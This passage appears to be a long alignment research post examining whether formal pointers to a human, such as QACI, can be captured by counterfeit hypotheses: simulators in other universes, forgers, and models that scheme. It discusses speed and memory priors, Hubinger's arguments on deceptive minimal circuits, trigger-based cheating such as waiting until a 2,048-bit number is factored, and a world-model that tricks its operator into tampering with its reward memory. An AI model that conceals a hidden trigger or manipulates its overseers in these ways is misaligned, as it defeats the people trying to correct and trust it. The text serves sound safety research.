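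### The same key in a simulation

In the worked example, the real-person hypothesis took 900 bits and the counterfeit 800. Suppose the key comes from events that our physics leaves to chance. A program that computes our history then has to include the outcomes of those events, which makes it 2,048 bits longer. The simulators don't know the key, but if their world has random input, they can use it to fill in the key in their simulation. The program that computes their world also needs 2,048 more bits to specify that input, so the counterfeit is still 100 bits shorter.

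The simulators don't need a reliable way to guess the key. They can run the same fraud for whatever key the random input gives them, and the pointer discards every case in which that key is wrong. In the remaining cases, they have the same advantage as before.

The key is much more useful if the simulators' world is deterministic and they can run only M sampled histories of ours. The chance that one of these histories contains the right key is about M/2^2048. With 10^100 histories, that is about 2^(−1716).

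However, the universal prior also includes longer programs that start the same deterministic world with 2,048 extra bits. In Conway's Game of Life, those bits could be a row of blocks that never change. Simulators who expected such a row could use it as their random input, and their program would be no longer than in the first case. The limit on M therefore protects the pointer only if simulators have no such place to look for the bits, or can't recognize it if they do.

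The key could also follow from our universe's starting conditions, in which case the honest program needs no extra bits to produce it. The table below adds this possibility to the worked example.

| How the key arises | Real-person hypothesis | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| From chance events, and the simulators have random input | 2,948 bits | 2,848 bits |
| From our starting conditions, and the simulators can recompute our history exactly | 900 bits | 800 bits |
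| From our starting conditions, but the simulators have to fill in the key at random | 900 bits | 2,848 bits |

The real person wins only in the last case, by 1,948 bits. The difficulty of recomputing our history protects the pointer there, and Christiano attached the same condition to his concession about real data. Quantum physics makes this case less likely. If every possible key occurs on some branch of history, the laws and starting conditions don't determine which branch is ours, so specifying it takes 2,048 bits again.

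A program that stores the key and prints it is even shorter than the counterfeit in the first case. It might take 2,100 bits, and it contains neither a person nor any simulators. A pointer that simply takes the shortest program therefore can't use a random key as its only data. QACI avoids this partly by requiring that g can replace the file, and partly by adding observations whose structure a real world explains. Storing Wikipedia word for word would take far more bits than storing the key. Leake rejects a suggestion to include the observations in the shared information, because programs could then return them as constants without finding them in the world.

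### Forgers on other branches

Like simulators in other universes, attackers in our own can use random input. Leake asks whether many-worlds physics would let hostile alien superintelligences in our universe forge any file or observation that people could create, but leaves the question open.

The arithmetic of the previous example suggests that aliens could forge the key. Suppose they generate 2,048 quantum random bits, treat the result as somebody's key, and prepare a fake person to answer for it. They have the right key on only one branch in 2^2048, but the real computer also produced that key on only that fraction of branches, so the two factors cancel. A longer key would lower both probabilities by the same factor, and the odds would depend on whose file takes fewer bits to find.

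The observations may help, since QACI starts its search from world-states that contain μ₁. But a world-state covers the whole universe, including the aliens, so they can appear in its future without copying Wikipedia. Leake suggests tying the world of the question more closely to the world in which the AI acts. Another idea, raised in the dialogue, is to let the AI look up observations on the internet as it needs them, so that the pointer refers to far more data than anyone could download in advance. Security concerns probably make this unworkable, as the dialogue acknowledges.

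### Secrets that are hard to compute

Entropy measures how uncertain a string is, while cryptographic hardness concerns how much computation it takes to find or forge one. A 2,048-bit random key has 2,048 bits of entropy, and no amount of computation will reveal it to someone with no information about it.

A one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, can turn a 128-bit secret into a 2,048-bit string that looks just as random but still has at most 128 bits of entropy. Finding the secret by trial and error could take 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. No computer on Earth could come close to that, but simulators in a universe with enough computing power might manage it. The universal prior ignores running time, so under it the long string is hardly more complex than the secret.

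QACI uses hardness to mark answers. The tag is defined as:

Sign(π, k) = H(π‖k)‖π

Here π is the answer, k is another string, and ‖ joins two strings. H is a function that Leake and Persson call ExpensiveHash. Its output has 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. Without the tag, a short answer such as "yes" would turn up by chance all over the world.

Leake and Persson list three requirements for H. People must be able to compute it, but the AI must be unable to, however capable it is. H must also take longer to compute than the correct versions of f and g would have time for, so that a program can't produce tagged answers while appearing to find them. Different inputs should rarely give the same output. One suggestion is a function that needs a quantum computer, combined with an AI restricted to classical ones. Leake and Persson have not yet specified such a function.

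In QACI, k is the question, and the first question can be a plain request for a good way to score actions. Anyone who knows the question and has enough computing power to compute H can therefore put a valid tag on any answer, whereas only the holder of a secret can produce an ordinary digital signature. Computing H is hard enough to stop a weak forger, but probably not an advanced civilization that appears later.

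Designers could add a private signing key, which would be a serious obstacle to forgers elsewhere in our universe. It would not stop simulators who copy everything in the person's memory and on their computer, because the simulated computer would hold the same key and sign whatever the simulators wanted. A test based on what the person knows can't distinguish them from a complete copy.

Hardness can still increase the computation the simulation requires. If H requires a quantum computer, simulators with only classical machines may need an enormous amount of computation to produce one tag. How much this helps depends on how heavily the prior penalizes computation.

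### Only answers from before the AI

A random key can't stay secret from the AI that the pointer governs, because the key is part of the definition of that AI's goal. The AI could forge any number of copies as soon as it starts. Leake's solution, partly inspired by an earlier proposal called PreDCA, requires the question to come before the answer and the answer to come before the AI's launch. The AI can't change what happened before its launch, so none of its forgeries would count.

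Leake and Persson include only part of this requirement in their formula. If F(x, y) is the weight of world-state y among the futures of world-state x, their condition is:

F(state with q, state with μ₂) > F(state with μ₂, state with q)

The condition requires the second set of observations, μ₂, to lie in the future of the random file more than the file lies in the future of μ₂. Since people collect μ₂ before they launch the AI, this places the file before the launch. The condition doesn't constrain when the answer comes.

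For answers, the formula relies on closeness in time. Each program f can use only the highest-weighted of the world-states where it finds a tagged answer, and these are normally the earliest. If the person answers after a week and a forger writes an answer in the same place a century later, f finds the person's answer and ignores the forgery.

A forger can avoid this by writing the answer somewhere else, where a different program will find it. The only disadvantage is that later states have lower weight. A century is about 5,200 weeks, so an answer after a century has roughly 1/27,000,000 of the weight of an answer after one week, leaving aside the branching of quantum histories. Because each bit of program length divides the weight by four, a location that takes 13 fewer bits to describe makes up for the delay. In the worked example, the simulators saved 250 bits on finding the person.

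A stricter rule would find the first instance of the AI and ignore every answer after it. This would exclude later forgeries by the AI and its successors, no matter how easy they were to find. It would not exclude aliens who were active before the launch, and civilizations around older stars could have had billions of years to prepare.

Another gap is that the person's week of thinking occurs only in the altered history, where somebody else might launch a hostile AI before the person finishes. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem. The designers of QACI would also have to make sure their own AI doesn't start during that week, even if in the real history they planned to launch it an hour after creating the file.

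### A simulation with its own launch

The stricter rule does not stop a full simulation in another universe. The simulated history contains a random file, a person who reads it, and later the launch of the AI. When QACI inserts the question, the simulators can supply their own answer before the simulated launch. The counterfeit keeps all its weight because the rule compares times within a single computed history, and in that history every event is in the right order.

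The rule can work against a simulation inside our universe. Suppose an AI takes over Earth and then simulates the laboratory where people built it, including its own launch. By the universe's own clock, everything in that simulation happens after the real launch, so the rule would exclude it.

But this works only if the search identifies the real launch as the first one. A program that reads the memory of the simulating computer may not detect a launch in an ordinary laboratory. It would then count the simulated launch as the first, and the forged answer comes before that launch. The rule would therefore have to choose one launch for all programs, perhaps the earliest that has a substantial share of the weight. If the required share is too low, somebody could plant a false launch before the real person's answer and exclude the person. If it is too high, forgers with most of the weight could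 make the rule choose the simulated launch.

The rule also depends on treating each universe as a separate program. If a single master program ran all possible universes in turns, it might compute the simulated launch before the original, so which launch counted as first would depend on the order of the turns.

Even without an attacker, it's unclear what counts as the first instance of an AI. The AI's code can't mark it, because Leake and Persson propose putting that code in μ₁, which exists before the question. A test run would cause the same problem. The designers need a marker that doesn't exist until just before the final launch, and they must know that the launch, the marker and the person's answer belong to the same history. This requires solving much of the location problem that the rule was supposed to simplify.

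### The cost of keeping one good copy

Secrecy matters most between the creation of the random file and the launch of the AI. Suppose an attacker steals the file an hour after its creation, saves a copy on another computer, and decides to answer any question that appears in the copy. In reality the copy contains only noise, so the attacker does nothing. But if QACI puts the question into that copy, the attacker answers it. This answer comes from a real human in our world before the AI exists, so it passes the tests of randomness and time order.

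Ordinary duplication is harder to prevent than theft. Computers keep copies of a file in memory, on disks and in backups. If there are nine copies that nobody reads, each as easy to find as the one in front of the person, the right location has only 10% of the weight, and because of the rescaling, each of the other nine has an equally large vote. The designers would have to create the file on an isolated machine, have the person read it immediately, and prevent the machine from making copies.

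The file also has to be large, because in Leake and Persson's formula a question and a tagged answer are each exactly as long as the original file, and the tag alone takes 268 megabytes. A real 2,048-bit key is only 256 bytes, enough for a short first question but not for a tagged answer. A file of several gigabytes has room for both but gives the machine more opportunities to make stray copies.

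Orthogonal describes QACI as its best candidate for a formal goal, and Leake and Persson believe their formalization fills in most of the critical details. But Leake expresses limited confidence in the current models of physics and time, and asks for help from people who know more physics. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists locating files as a separate line of research.

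A possible successor, QACI 2, would drop the random file and identify the person as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. The designers would no longer have to protect a key or track down its copies. But the pointer would depend entirely on finding the right computer, and a full simulation also contains that computer, with a simulated person in front of it.

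## Do penalties on computing time or a different measure of simplicity keep counterfeits out?

A full simulation copies every key and timestamp in the person's surroundings, but it seems to need far more computing than a program that computes our world directly. The universal prior doesn't penalize this extra computing. Designers could use a prior that does, or they could measure program length in a different programming language.

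### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p, x), over every program p that prints x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Under this time-charged complexity, doubling a program's running time adds as much to its total as one extra bit of length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20, and a 15-bit program that takes eight steps has a total of 18, so the longer program is counted as simpler.

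A speed prior turns this idea into a probability distribution. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed one because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a variant of their own. Apart from constant factors, the two are:

Schmidhuber's prior: S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

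The variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Both sums cover every program that prints x. The variant follows Levin's measure exactly. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior, so an extra bit divides a program's weight by four, while doubling its running time only halves the weight.

Filan and colleagues prove that both priors predict well when the data are easy to compute. If a program can produce a sequence in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the length. The variant has a similar guarantee for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this second guarantee for Schmidhuber's prior, and Filan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't hold.

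Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, but only slowly. The algorithms that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for either. If one did, a program could use it to quickly compute the sequence that always contradicts the prior's forecast. The prior should learn a sequence that is so easy to compute after relatively few mistakes, yet its forecasts would be wrong every time.

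These theorems give a pointer little protection, since nobody checks the one answer that matters. Filan and colleagues also show that the variant assigns at most 1/t of its weight, in total, to data that no program can produce within t steps. But this bound limits the weight of slow data before they are observed. Once the pointer has its data, only the relative weights of the programs that fit them matter.

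They also show that as the data grow, programs whose running time grows faster than some rival's lose their entire share. A simulation that is always 10^20 times slower than the world it copies would escape this, because the ratio between their running times never changes.

### The worked example with running time included

A penalty on computing time depends on how many times longer the counterfeit takes to run than the real-person hypothesis. The counterfeit predicts what somebody will type by simulating a civilization. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out, the simulators have to gain control of their universe, work out its physics and simulate other universes before they can influence anything. The real-person hypothesis is slow too, since it may compute our universe from the Big Bang onward.

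In the worked example, the counterfeit's program was 800 bits long and the real person's was 900. Suppose the counterfeit runs 10^20 times longer. Since 10^20 is about 2^66, Levin's charge takes away 66 bits of its lead and leaves 34. The odds in its favor fall from about 10^30 to about 10^10, and they would reach even only if the counterfeit ran 10^30 times longer. The result changes with the rate at which a prior charges for time:

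| Prior | Counterfeit's gain from length | Its loss from running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 100 bits | none | Counterfeit leads by 100 |
| S_Kt, one bit per doubling | 100 bits | 66 bits | Counterfeit leads by 34 |
| S_Fast, with length counted twice | 200 bits | 66 bits | Counterfeit leads by 134 |
| Two bits per doubling | 100 bits | 133 bits | Real person leads by 33 |

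Schmidhuber's prior is worse for the real person than the universal prior. The program weights in Leake and Persson's version of QACI penalize each doubling of computing time by two bits, but they also penalize each bit of program length by two bits. In this example, they would leave the counterfeit 67 bits ahead.

The result also depends on the choice of reference machine. Filan and colleagues assume that a universal machine can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, and their theorems hold despite that slowdown. But if one machine needs t² steps wherever another, equally correct machine needs t, a ratio of 10^20 becomes 10^40, and the real person outweighs the counterfeit under S_Kt.

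### How simulators could save time

The factor of 10^20 is invented, and the true one could be much smaller, because the stages of the simulators' work add up rather than multiply. If they take as long to evolve as they later take to simulate us, the total time doubles, which adds one bit to the penalty. The largest increase comes from running one world inside another, because the program has to compute the simulators' whole universe, including stars and empty space, for every step of the simulation.

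Simulators can reduce that computing time by copying only the part of our universe they need. The Earth takes up about one part in 4 × 10^59 of the observable universe's volume. If running time is proportional to volume, a detailed simulation of the Earth alone saves about 198 bits' worth of time, three times the penalty in the example. Nearly all of the remaining computing time then goes to evolving the simulators. If their universe takes as long to compute as ours, the two programs have about the same running time, and the counterfeit regains its full 100-bit lead. If their universe is faster to compute, the speed prior helps the counterfeit. Xu allows that a universe with very fast agents might dominate a speed prior in this way.

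How much simulators can reduce computing time depends on knowing what to simulate. If they need the Earth's exact history, they may have to compute much of its surroundings too, but they may be able to approximate distant galaxies and simulate the laboratory in detail. Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which proposed a confined AI and originally relied on a speed prior, led to a discussion in which Christiano suggested that simulated aliens could turn a simple model of a world into a fast approximation.

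An honest program could do the same if it included an instruction to look for fast approximations to a given physics. The simulators would then have an advantage only if they could use their understanding of physics to find better shortcuts than a short search procedure could. Nobody has written out either program, or the honest bridge rule.

### A model of the brain alone

A program that computes only the person's brain would run much faster than one that computes a universe. It would also avoid another difficulty, which Christiano raised in 2011. If our universe has a short description, the shortest specification of a human's behavior is essentially that description, and we learn nothing from it about the human in particular.

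Levin's time penalty is too small to offset the length of a brain model. Suppose the brain model is a billion bits longer than the program for our world, which is a low guess for an organ with roughly 10^14 connections. (Details of the person that came about by pure chance add the same length to both programs, so they don't affect the difference.) Suppose also that the brain model takes 10^21 steps to reproduce a month of behavior, and that the program for our world takes 10^120. The brain model is then faster by a factor of 10^99, but this reduces its penalty by only 329 bits relative to the program for our world, so its total is still almost a billion bits higher.

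The prior would have to penalize each doubling of running time by about three million bits to make up the difference. No plausible gap in running time between two physical computations is large enough for a logarithmic penalty to close that difference.

The brain model also competes with a program that simulates no person and just prints a stored copy of the recording. If the recording contains fewer than a billion bits, this program is both shorter and faster than the brain model. Someone typing five eight-bit characters a second would need about 290 days without a break to produce a billion bits. Video or brain scans would produce them much sooner, but designers who wanted the brain model to win would still have to collect a great deal of data.

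### Can a fast program afford to scheme?

Another hope is that speed priors will penalize dishonesty, because a program that keeps checking whether it is time to cheat does more work than one that simply performs its task. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues against this hope for machine learning.

A minimal circuit is the smallest fixed network of logic gates that performs a task well enough. Suppose the way to handle a large set of tasks with the fewest gates is to search for a good policy for each task and then run it, much as people train a neural network and then use it. Suppose also that the search finds a cheating policy for one of the tasks. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task. The minimal circuit for the combined task contains the same search, so it runs the cheating policy when that task comes up.

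This can happen because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose a search tries a million candidates for one second each, and the winner then spends ten seconds scheming. The total running time rises by a thousandth of a percent, and Levin's penalty for that is about 0.00001 bits. Hubinger describes the missing ingredient as a way to make the circuit's own search favor minimal circuits too, but leaves open how to do this.

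One commenter asked why the fastest program would search when it could contain the right policies from the start. Hubinger replied that for a varied enough set of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, storing the answers takes more computation than finding them. The commenter still expected good built-in heuristics to beat a search. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any behavior, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that some search produces a cheating policy.

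*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues for penalizing both computing time and program length. It compares an honest program, which stores the objective it should pursue, with two dishonest ones. The first stores the same objective and adds a test for when to cheat, such as whether anybody has factored a particular 2,048-bit number. The test makes it slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so both penalties favor the honest one. The second stores only a very simple goal of its own, which makes it shorter than the honest program. But it is slower, because every time it runs it has to work out that pretending to be honest serves this goal, and then what an honest program would do.

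The outcome then depends on whether storing a fact is penalized less than working it out again. The essay argues that it usually is, because working something out involves considering and rejecting alternatives. It presents this as an intuition that experiments could test.

Simulators resemble the program that works everything out. In the worked example, the honest bridge rule stores 250 more bits than the simulators need to find the person. The simulators use 150 bits for their physics and output channel and another 66 for running time, so working out whom to imitate takes 34 fewer bits than storing it. The essay concedes that the time penalty may lose its effect when a program keeps memory between tasks, since it can compute a result once and reuse it. Simulators have the same advantage because they work out their target once and can then print as much data as the pointer requires.

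*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a later essay by Hubinger, considers a similar choice between an honest program, which reports what an AI believes, and a rival that reports what a human would believe. Hubinger says speed penalties help the honest program but work only alongside a simplicity prior, and can't fully solve the problem if the honest program may be arbitrarily more complex than its rival. The same limit applies to counterfeit humans, because Levin's penalty for a 10^20-fold overhead in computing time is 66 bits whether the complexity gap is 100 bits or 10,000.

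In a review of Xu's account, Kosoy objects more broadly that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian agent, and enough intelligence to reason about which universes produce simulators. Any powerful reasoner has to prefer simple explanations, so Kosoy argues that speed priors and neural networks are vulnerable too. Such a reasoner can estimate what simulators tend to want without running their universe, which takes far less time than the 10^20 assumed in the example.

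Kosoy describes this picture only informally and leaves the formal analysis for later. It applies most clearly to the AI that has to estimate the pointer's answer. In the definition itself, the running times of particular programs still matter, and a steep enough penalty on computing time could rank the real person above the counterfeits.

### What the penalty does to the real person

Steep penalties on computing time also count against the true physics, especially if the reference machine is an ordinary computer. Directly simulating n entangled two-state particles means tracking 2^n numbers, so each extra particle doubles the work and adds one bit under Levin's penalty. An exact simulation of 1,000 such particles would add more bits than the entire 900-bit program for the real person, and a billion would add enough for even the brain model to win. Nobody knows an efficient way to simulate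 quantum systems in general, so the guarantee that Filan and colleagues prove for random sources may not cover our world.

An honest program could approximate the quantum physics, since a person's behavior probably doesn't depend on calculating it exactly. But the program would need extra text to describe the approximation. A program that describes a universe with simple classical rules wouldn't need that text, because simulators in that universe could devise an approximation themselves.

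Measuring time on a quantum computer would remove most of this penalty. It might also help against some counterfeits if designers combined it with the tag that QACI attaches to answers. Suppose a quantum computer can compute the tag easily but an ordinary one needs 2^200 steps. The honest program could then produce the tag with little penalty, while simulators in a classical universe would face a penalty of up to 200 bits. Simulators with quantum computers would face almost no extra penalty.

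A speed prior can also replace the person with a rough imitation that takes less computation to run. Cohen expects an AI with such a prior to begin with rough models of the world and of the human it observes, and to need evidence before it considers slower ones. An AI that keeps receiving data can move past these rough models, but a pointer has only the data that its designers collected. A model that predicts a month of the person's ordinary behavior may be poor at predicting what they would conclude after centuries of reflection.

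The reflection itself takes computing time. Suppose a brain model reproduces one month of recordings and then runs for 500 years. Its total running time rises about 6,000-fold, which adds between 12 and 13 bits to its penalty. If a switch to a crude imitation at the end of the recordings can be specified in fewer bits than that, the imitation scores as simpler. The switch would save almost nothing for a program that computes the whole universe, because that program has already simulated 13.8 billion years before the 500 begin.

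*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) reviews earlier arguments and lists the same general concern, that speed priors reward shortcuts and may fail badly on unfamiliar cases. It suggests that also preferring simplicity might prevent this in practice. Christiano, in the discussion with Cohen, thinks it plausible that the computationally simplest model of a box with a person in it is a physical model of the box, though he is less optimistic about this than he thinks Cohen is.

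The review also suggests measuring complexity by the number of gates in a circuit, which reflects both length and running time. This would penalize a pointer far more heavily. A circuit has no loops, so every step of a computation needs its own gates, and the brain model in the earlier example would need around 10^21 of them for a month of behavior. A recording of ten billion bits would need only about ten billion gates. The smallest circuit would therefore contain the recording and no person. Leake's objection to an exponential penalty on time applies here too.

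### Choosing a language that favors the person

Designers could also measure length in a programming language that makes the person easy to describe. The language might include the known laws of physics as a built-in instruction, or a description of how laptops store files.

The choice of programming language can lengthen a counterfeit's program by no more than the size of a translator. Xu illustrates this with a version of Python that deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless it occurs ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest solution to almost any task in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and write only that command with each letter repeated ten times. Without such a command, a counterfeit's program could include its own interpreter for a more convenient language.

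Built-in physics would help against simulators whose laws are different from ours. If it shortens the description of our physics in the worked example from 400 bits to 20, the real-person hypothesis takes 520 bits, while a counterfeit that has to describe different laws still takes 800. But the counterfeit's universe might have the same laws as ours and different starting conditions, as in Dai's comparison of Predictoria and Adversaria. If the 50 extra bits in the counterfeit's physics describe those conditions, the built-in instruction shortens the counterfeit by 380 bits too, to 420, which is still 100 bits shorter than the real-person hypothesis.

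To favor the person over rivals with the same physics, the language would need a short name for the person's location. Such a name could solve the problem, since it might shorten the bridge rule from 500 bits to ten. But its definition would have to identify the right person in a computed universe, and designers who could write that definition would already have the program that the pointer is supposed to find. Definitions of partial landmarks, such as a planet with computers on it, are easier to write, but they save fewer bits and may also match simulated planets.

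Designers also don't know which universes contain simulators, so they can't easily choose a language that makes all of those universes long to describe. A language that made the descriptions of all but one in a million of them too long to matter would reduce the simulators' combined weight by about 20 bits, leaving the counterfeit with 80 of its 100 bits. The remaining simulators could then recover much of the lost weight by concentrating on people who use that language.

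## Can suspect hypotheses be excluded outright?

Excluding a hypothesis means giving it zero weight, after which no data can bring it back. A hypothesis with a very low weight can still recover. If it starts 100 bits behind a rival and then predicts the data 150 bits better, it finishes 50 bits ahead. In the worked example, the counterfeit's shorter program could offset gradual penalties on running time, but if designers exclude that program, its 100-bit lead no longer matters. It is hard to choose a rule that removes the counterfeits and keeps the real-person hypothesis without already knowing which programs are which.

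### Caps on length and running time

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed a cut-down form of induction that considers only strings of N bits, weights them equally, and runs each as a program for at most T steps. If N = 1,000, a ten-bit program begins 2^990 of the 2^1000 strings, because the remaining 990 bits can be anything. Its weight is therefore 2^(−10), the same as under the universal prior.

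The commenter claims that, as with the full universal prior, the total error exceeds that of any predictor within the caps by at most that predictor's description length. Another commenter replies that a program with its own goals can stay well below this limit by waiting for the right moment to make a false prediction, or by being wrong only about hypothetical choices that nobody is likely to make. A pointer's question is hypothetical, so the error bound doesn't cover it.

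In the worked example, the counterfeit takes 800 bits and the real person takes 900, so any cap on length that excludes the counterfeit also excludes the person.

A cap on running time could work better than a penalty. Suppose the program for our world takes 10^120 steps and the counterfeit takes 10^140. A cap of 10^130 steps excludes the counterfeit completely, whereas a penalty of one bit per doubling left it 34 bits ahead. No computer could run for that many steps, but none has to, because nobody needs to evaluate a pointer's definition directly. The designers would need to know roughly how long both programs take, though. Simulators who copy only the Earth from inside a small universe might also need fewer steps than the program for our world, and then any cap that excluded them would exclude the person too.

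Running the predictor requires a far lower cap. The second commenter objects that such a cap will usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs are not scientific hypotheses about the world. The search may instead settle on another prediction algorithm, which could have a worse prior or goals of its own.

The first commenter answers that he only wants a predictor that works, and that most of science outside particle physics consists of approximations that are easy to compute. He also doubts that a general-purpose predictor would ever be the shortest way to produce a specific one. His critic thinks it could be, because a moderately complex world may take more bits to describe than many learning algorithms. Neither has calculated the lengths. The first commenter's answer is reasonable for forecasting, but a pointer has to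 pick out one particular person, and a program can predict that person's recorded behavior without containing them.

### Memory limits and the unambitious AI

Cohen first proposed the confined AI with a speed prior, but a later version used a prior based on memory. The published version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), describes an AI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI tries to maximize only the reward it receives during the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it causes outside the room can affect that reward.

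The AI has to learn this fact, and it might learn something else instead. For example, it could model its reward as whatever number a memory cell in its computer eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having somebody tamper with that cell later. Both models fit the data equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues try to separate these models by how much memory they use. Each world-model is a program that has unlimited memory between episodes but can use only ℓ cells during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The honest model can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events as well as the room.

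This penalty approaches exclusion as β shrinks. With β = 1/2, each extra cell adds one bit to the penalty, so a rival that is 100 bits shorter still ranks lower if it uses more than 100 extra cells. With β = 2^(−101), one extra cell is enough to outweigh the same advantage in length.

Their safety theorem depends on two assumptions:

- **Prior Support:** the true environment is among the world-models that the AI considers. (The human mentor who guides the AI's exploration must also be among the policies it considers.)
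- **Space Requirements:** any model that is accurate enough about all future episodes, but is not benign, uses more memory during an episode than the true model does.

A model is benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that the AI's actions caused during the same episode. The theorem then states:

lim(β→0) P(from some episode onward, the leading world-model is benign) = 1

So a severe enough penalty makes it almost certain that the AI eventually loses any reason to influence the outside world. As evidence for the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard for game-like tasks used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept. It addresses the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but not whether a deceptive model needs more memory than an honest one.

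"Benign" here is also a weaker condition than a pointer requires, because a model could contain an impostor and still qualify as long as the AI had no incentive to act outside the room.

### Simulated aliens that predict accurately

Wei Dai raised the problem of impostors in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the proposal still used a speed prior. Because that prior penalizes exact simulations of quantum physics, the leading world-model might be a program containing an alien superintelligence. The superintelligence would invent fast ways to predict the operator and eventually produce an output that takes control of the operator's mind.

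Cohen replied that an honest program could run the same prediction algorithm without the aliens, and would be faster because it would never have to work out when to betray. Dai answered that it might also be much longer. He compared the problem to finding the shortest program that gets a robot from an undeveloped planet to another star. A list of every invention the robot needs would be very long, whereas a general intelligence could invent them along the way. Christiano's suggestion that aliens could derive fast approximations supports Dai, since the physics the aliens start from may take far fewer bits to describe than the approximations. Cohen thought that a short search procedure could also find the approximations.

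Replacing the time penalty with a memory penalty only partly answers Dai. The simulators can do most of their work between episodes, when memory is unlimited, and load a compact predictor before the next episode starts. They can also decide between episodes whether to cheat in the next one, which need not take extra memory during the episode.

The theorem still holds despite this because a model that cheats makes wrong predictions, which eventually count against it. But as Christiano pointed out about the earlier version, such a theorem is consistent with the aliens causing trouble any finite number of times. The published theorem also covers only what happens eventually, so it doesn't help when a pointer's decisive question is asked only once.

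Another commenter suggested a world-model that correctly predicts rewards for the actions a human mentor would take, but predicts zero reward for any other action that doesn't suit its goals. The AI avoids those actions, so it never discovers that the predictions are false. Cohen answered that the assumptions rule out this model if it selects which actions to discourage based on their effects outside the room, and that otherwise the model is benign.

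Leike and Hutter prove that a similar trap can exist in a universal prior. They construct an environment that matches ordinary predictions while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Data gathered under the policy never lower that environment's weight. A pointer's hypothetical question resembles an untried action.

Cohen also suggested excluding programs that run too quickly. With a heavy penalty on running time, the fastest programs lead at first, but they may be too crude to be useful. Designers could exclude every program that takes fewer than s steps per episode and slowly raise s until the AI performs as well as a human. If malign models always take longer than the corresponding benign ones by some factor, the AI should reach a useful benign model first. There is no comparable performance test for a pointer, so its designers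 wouldn't know when to stop raising s.

A memory penalty raises a further problem when the data are fixed. As β approaches zero, the leading program is the one that reproduces the data with the least working memory. A program that stores a finite recording in its instructions can use almost no working memory, but it contains no person. Cohen's AI would soon discard such a program because new data would contradict it.

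### Only models of a brain

Designers could exclude hypotheses that model whole universes by considering only models of a human brain. They would specify a general form with neurons, connections and learning rules, then fit the details to recordings of the person. This suits Christiano's pointer but not QACI, which has to locate its file within a model of a world.

Under this restriction, a brain model no longer has to compete with the much shorter program for our world or with a stored copy of the recording. The restriction also protects against simulators in another universe, because a network the size of a brain is too small to compute a universe in which they could evolve.

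A class broad enough to include every human brain might still include a smaller kind of counterfeit, because people can impersonate one another. Some brains in the class could act like the referenced person while pursuing other aims. Such a brain would need both a model of the person and its own aims, which probably makes it more complicated than the person's own brain. These brains seem a much smaller threat than simulators under the universal prior, but only if the designers' measure of complexity favors ordinary human brains.

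That measure would have a lot of influence, because the recordings may leave most of the brain undetermined. If each of 10^14 connections takes just one bit to specify, the designers need at least 10^14 bits of informative data. At the typing speed in the earlier example, the person would take about 79,000 years to produce them. Brain scans could supply data much faster, but only if they measured the features that affect the person's judgment.

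The designers also have to know which features those are before they define the class. A model that omits hormones might predict a month of typing well. A model that omits the slow processes by which people form memories and change in character might also predict that typing well, but then fail during centuries of reflection.

### When the true model is excluded

Suppose a woman named Ana approves a plan if its benefits exceed its costs and somebody could later undo it. The designers record 40 of her decisions. Five of the plans were irreversible, and Ana rejected all five. Those five also happened to be the only plans that cost more than a million dollars.

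To decide whether a plan is reversible, a model has to work out the plan's consequences in the wider world. The designers worry about programs that simulate worlds, so they allow only models that use a plan's stated costs and benefits. This excludes the true model. The best remaining model approves a plan if its benefits exceed its costs and it costs no more than a million dollars.

| | True model | Best allowed model |
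|---|---|---|
| Second condition for approval | Somebody could undo the plan | Costs no more than $1 million |
| Description length | 40 bits | 52 bits |
| Recorded decisions it gets right | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Probability if both are allowed | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Probability after the exclusion | 0% | 100% |
| Launch an AI that nobody can switch off, for $10,000, with large expected benefits | Reject | Approve |

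If the designers had allowed both models, the true one would have led by 12 bits, or about 4,000 to one. After the exclusion, the wrong model has all the probability and gives the wrong answer to the question that matters, even though nobody has tried to deceive the designers. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, and an AI that consults Ana only when its models disagree would find no disagreement and wouldn't consult her.

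The error bound for capped induction doesn't prevent this, since it compares the predictor only with other programs inside the caps. The Prior Support assumption rules out such a failure for Cohen's AI. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer journal version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) again make all their results about the AI's intelligence depend on it. They note that it requires an enormous class of models, such as the set of all computable functions. But a class that large also contains every computable simulation that a hostile civilization might run.

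### Leaving out simulation hypotheses

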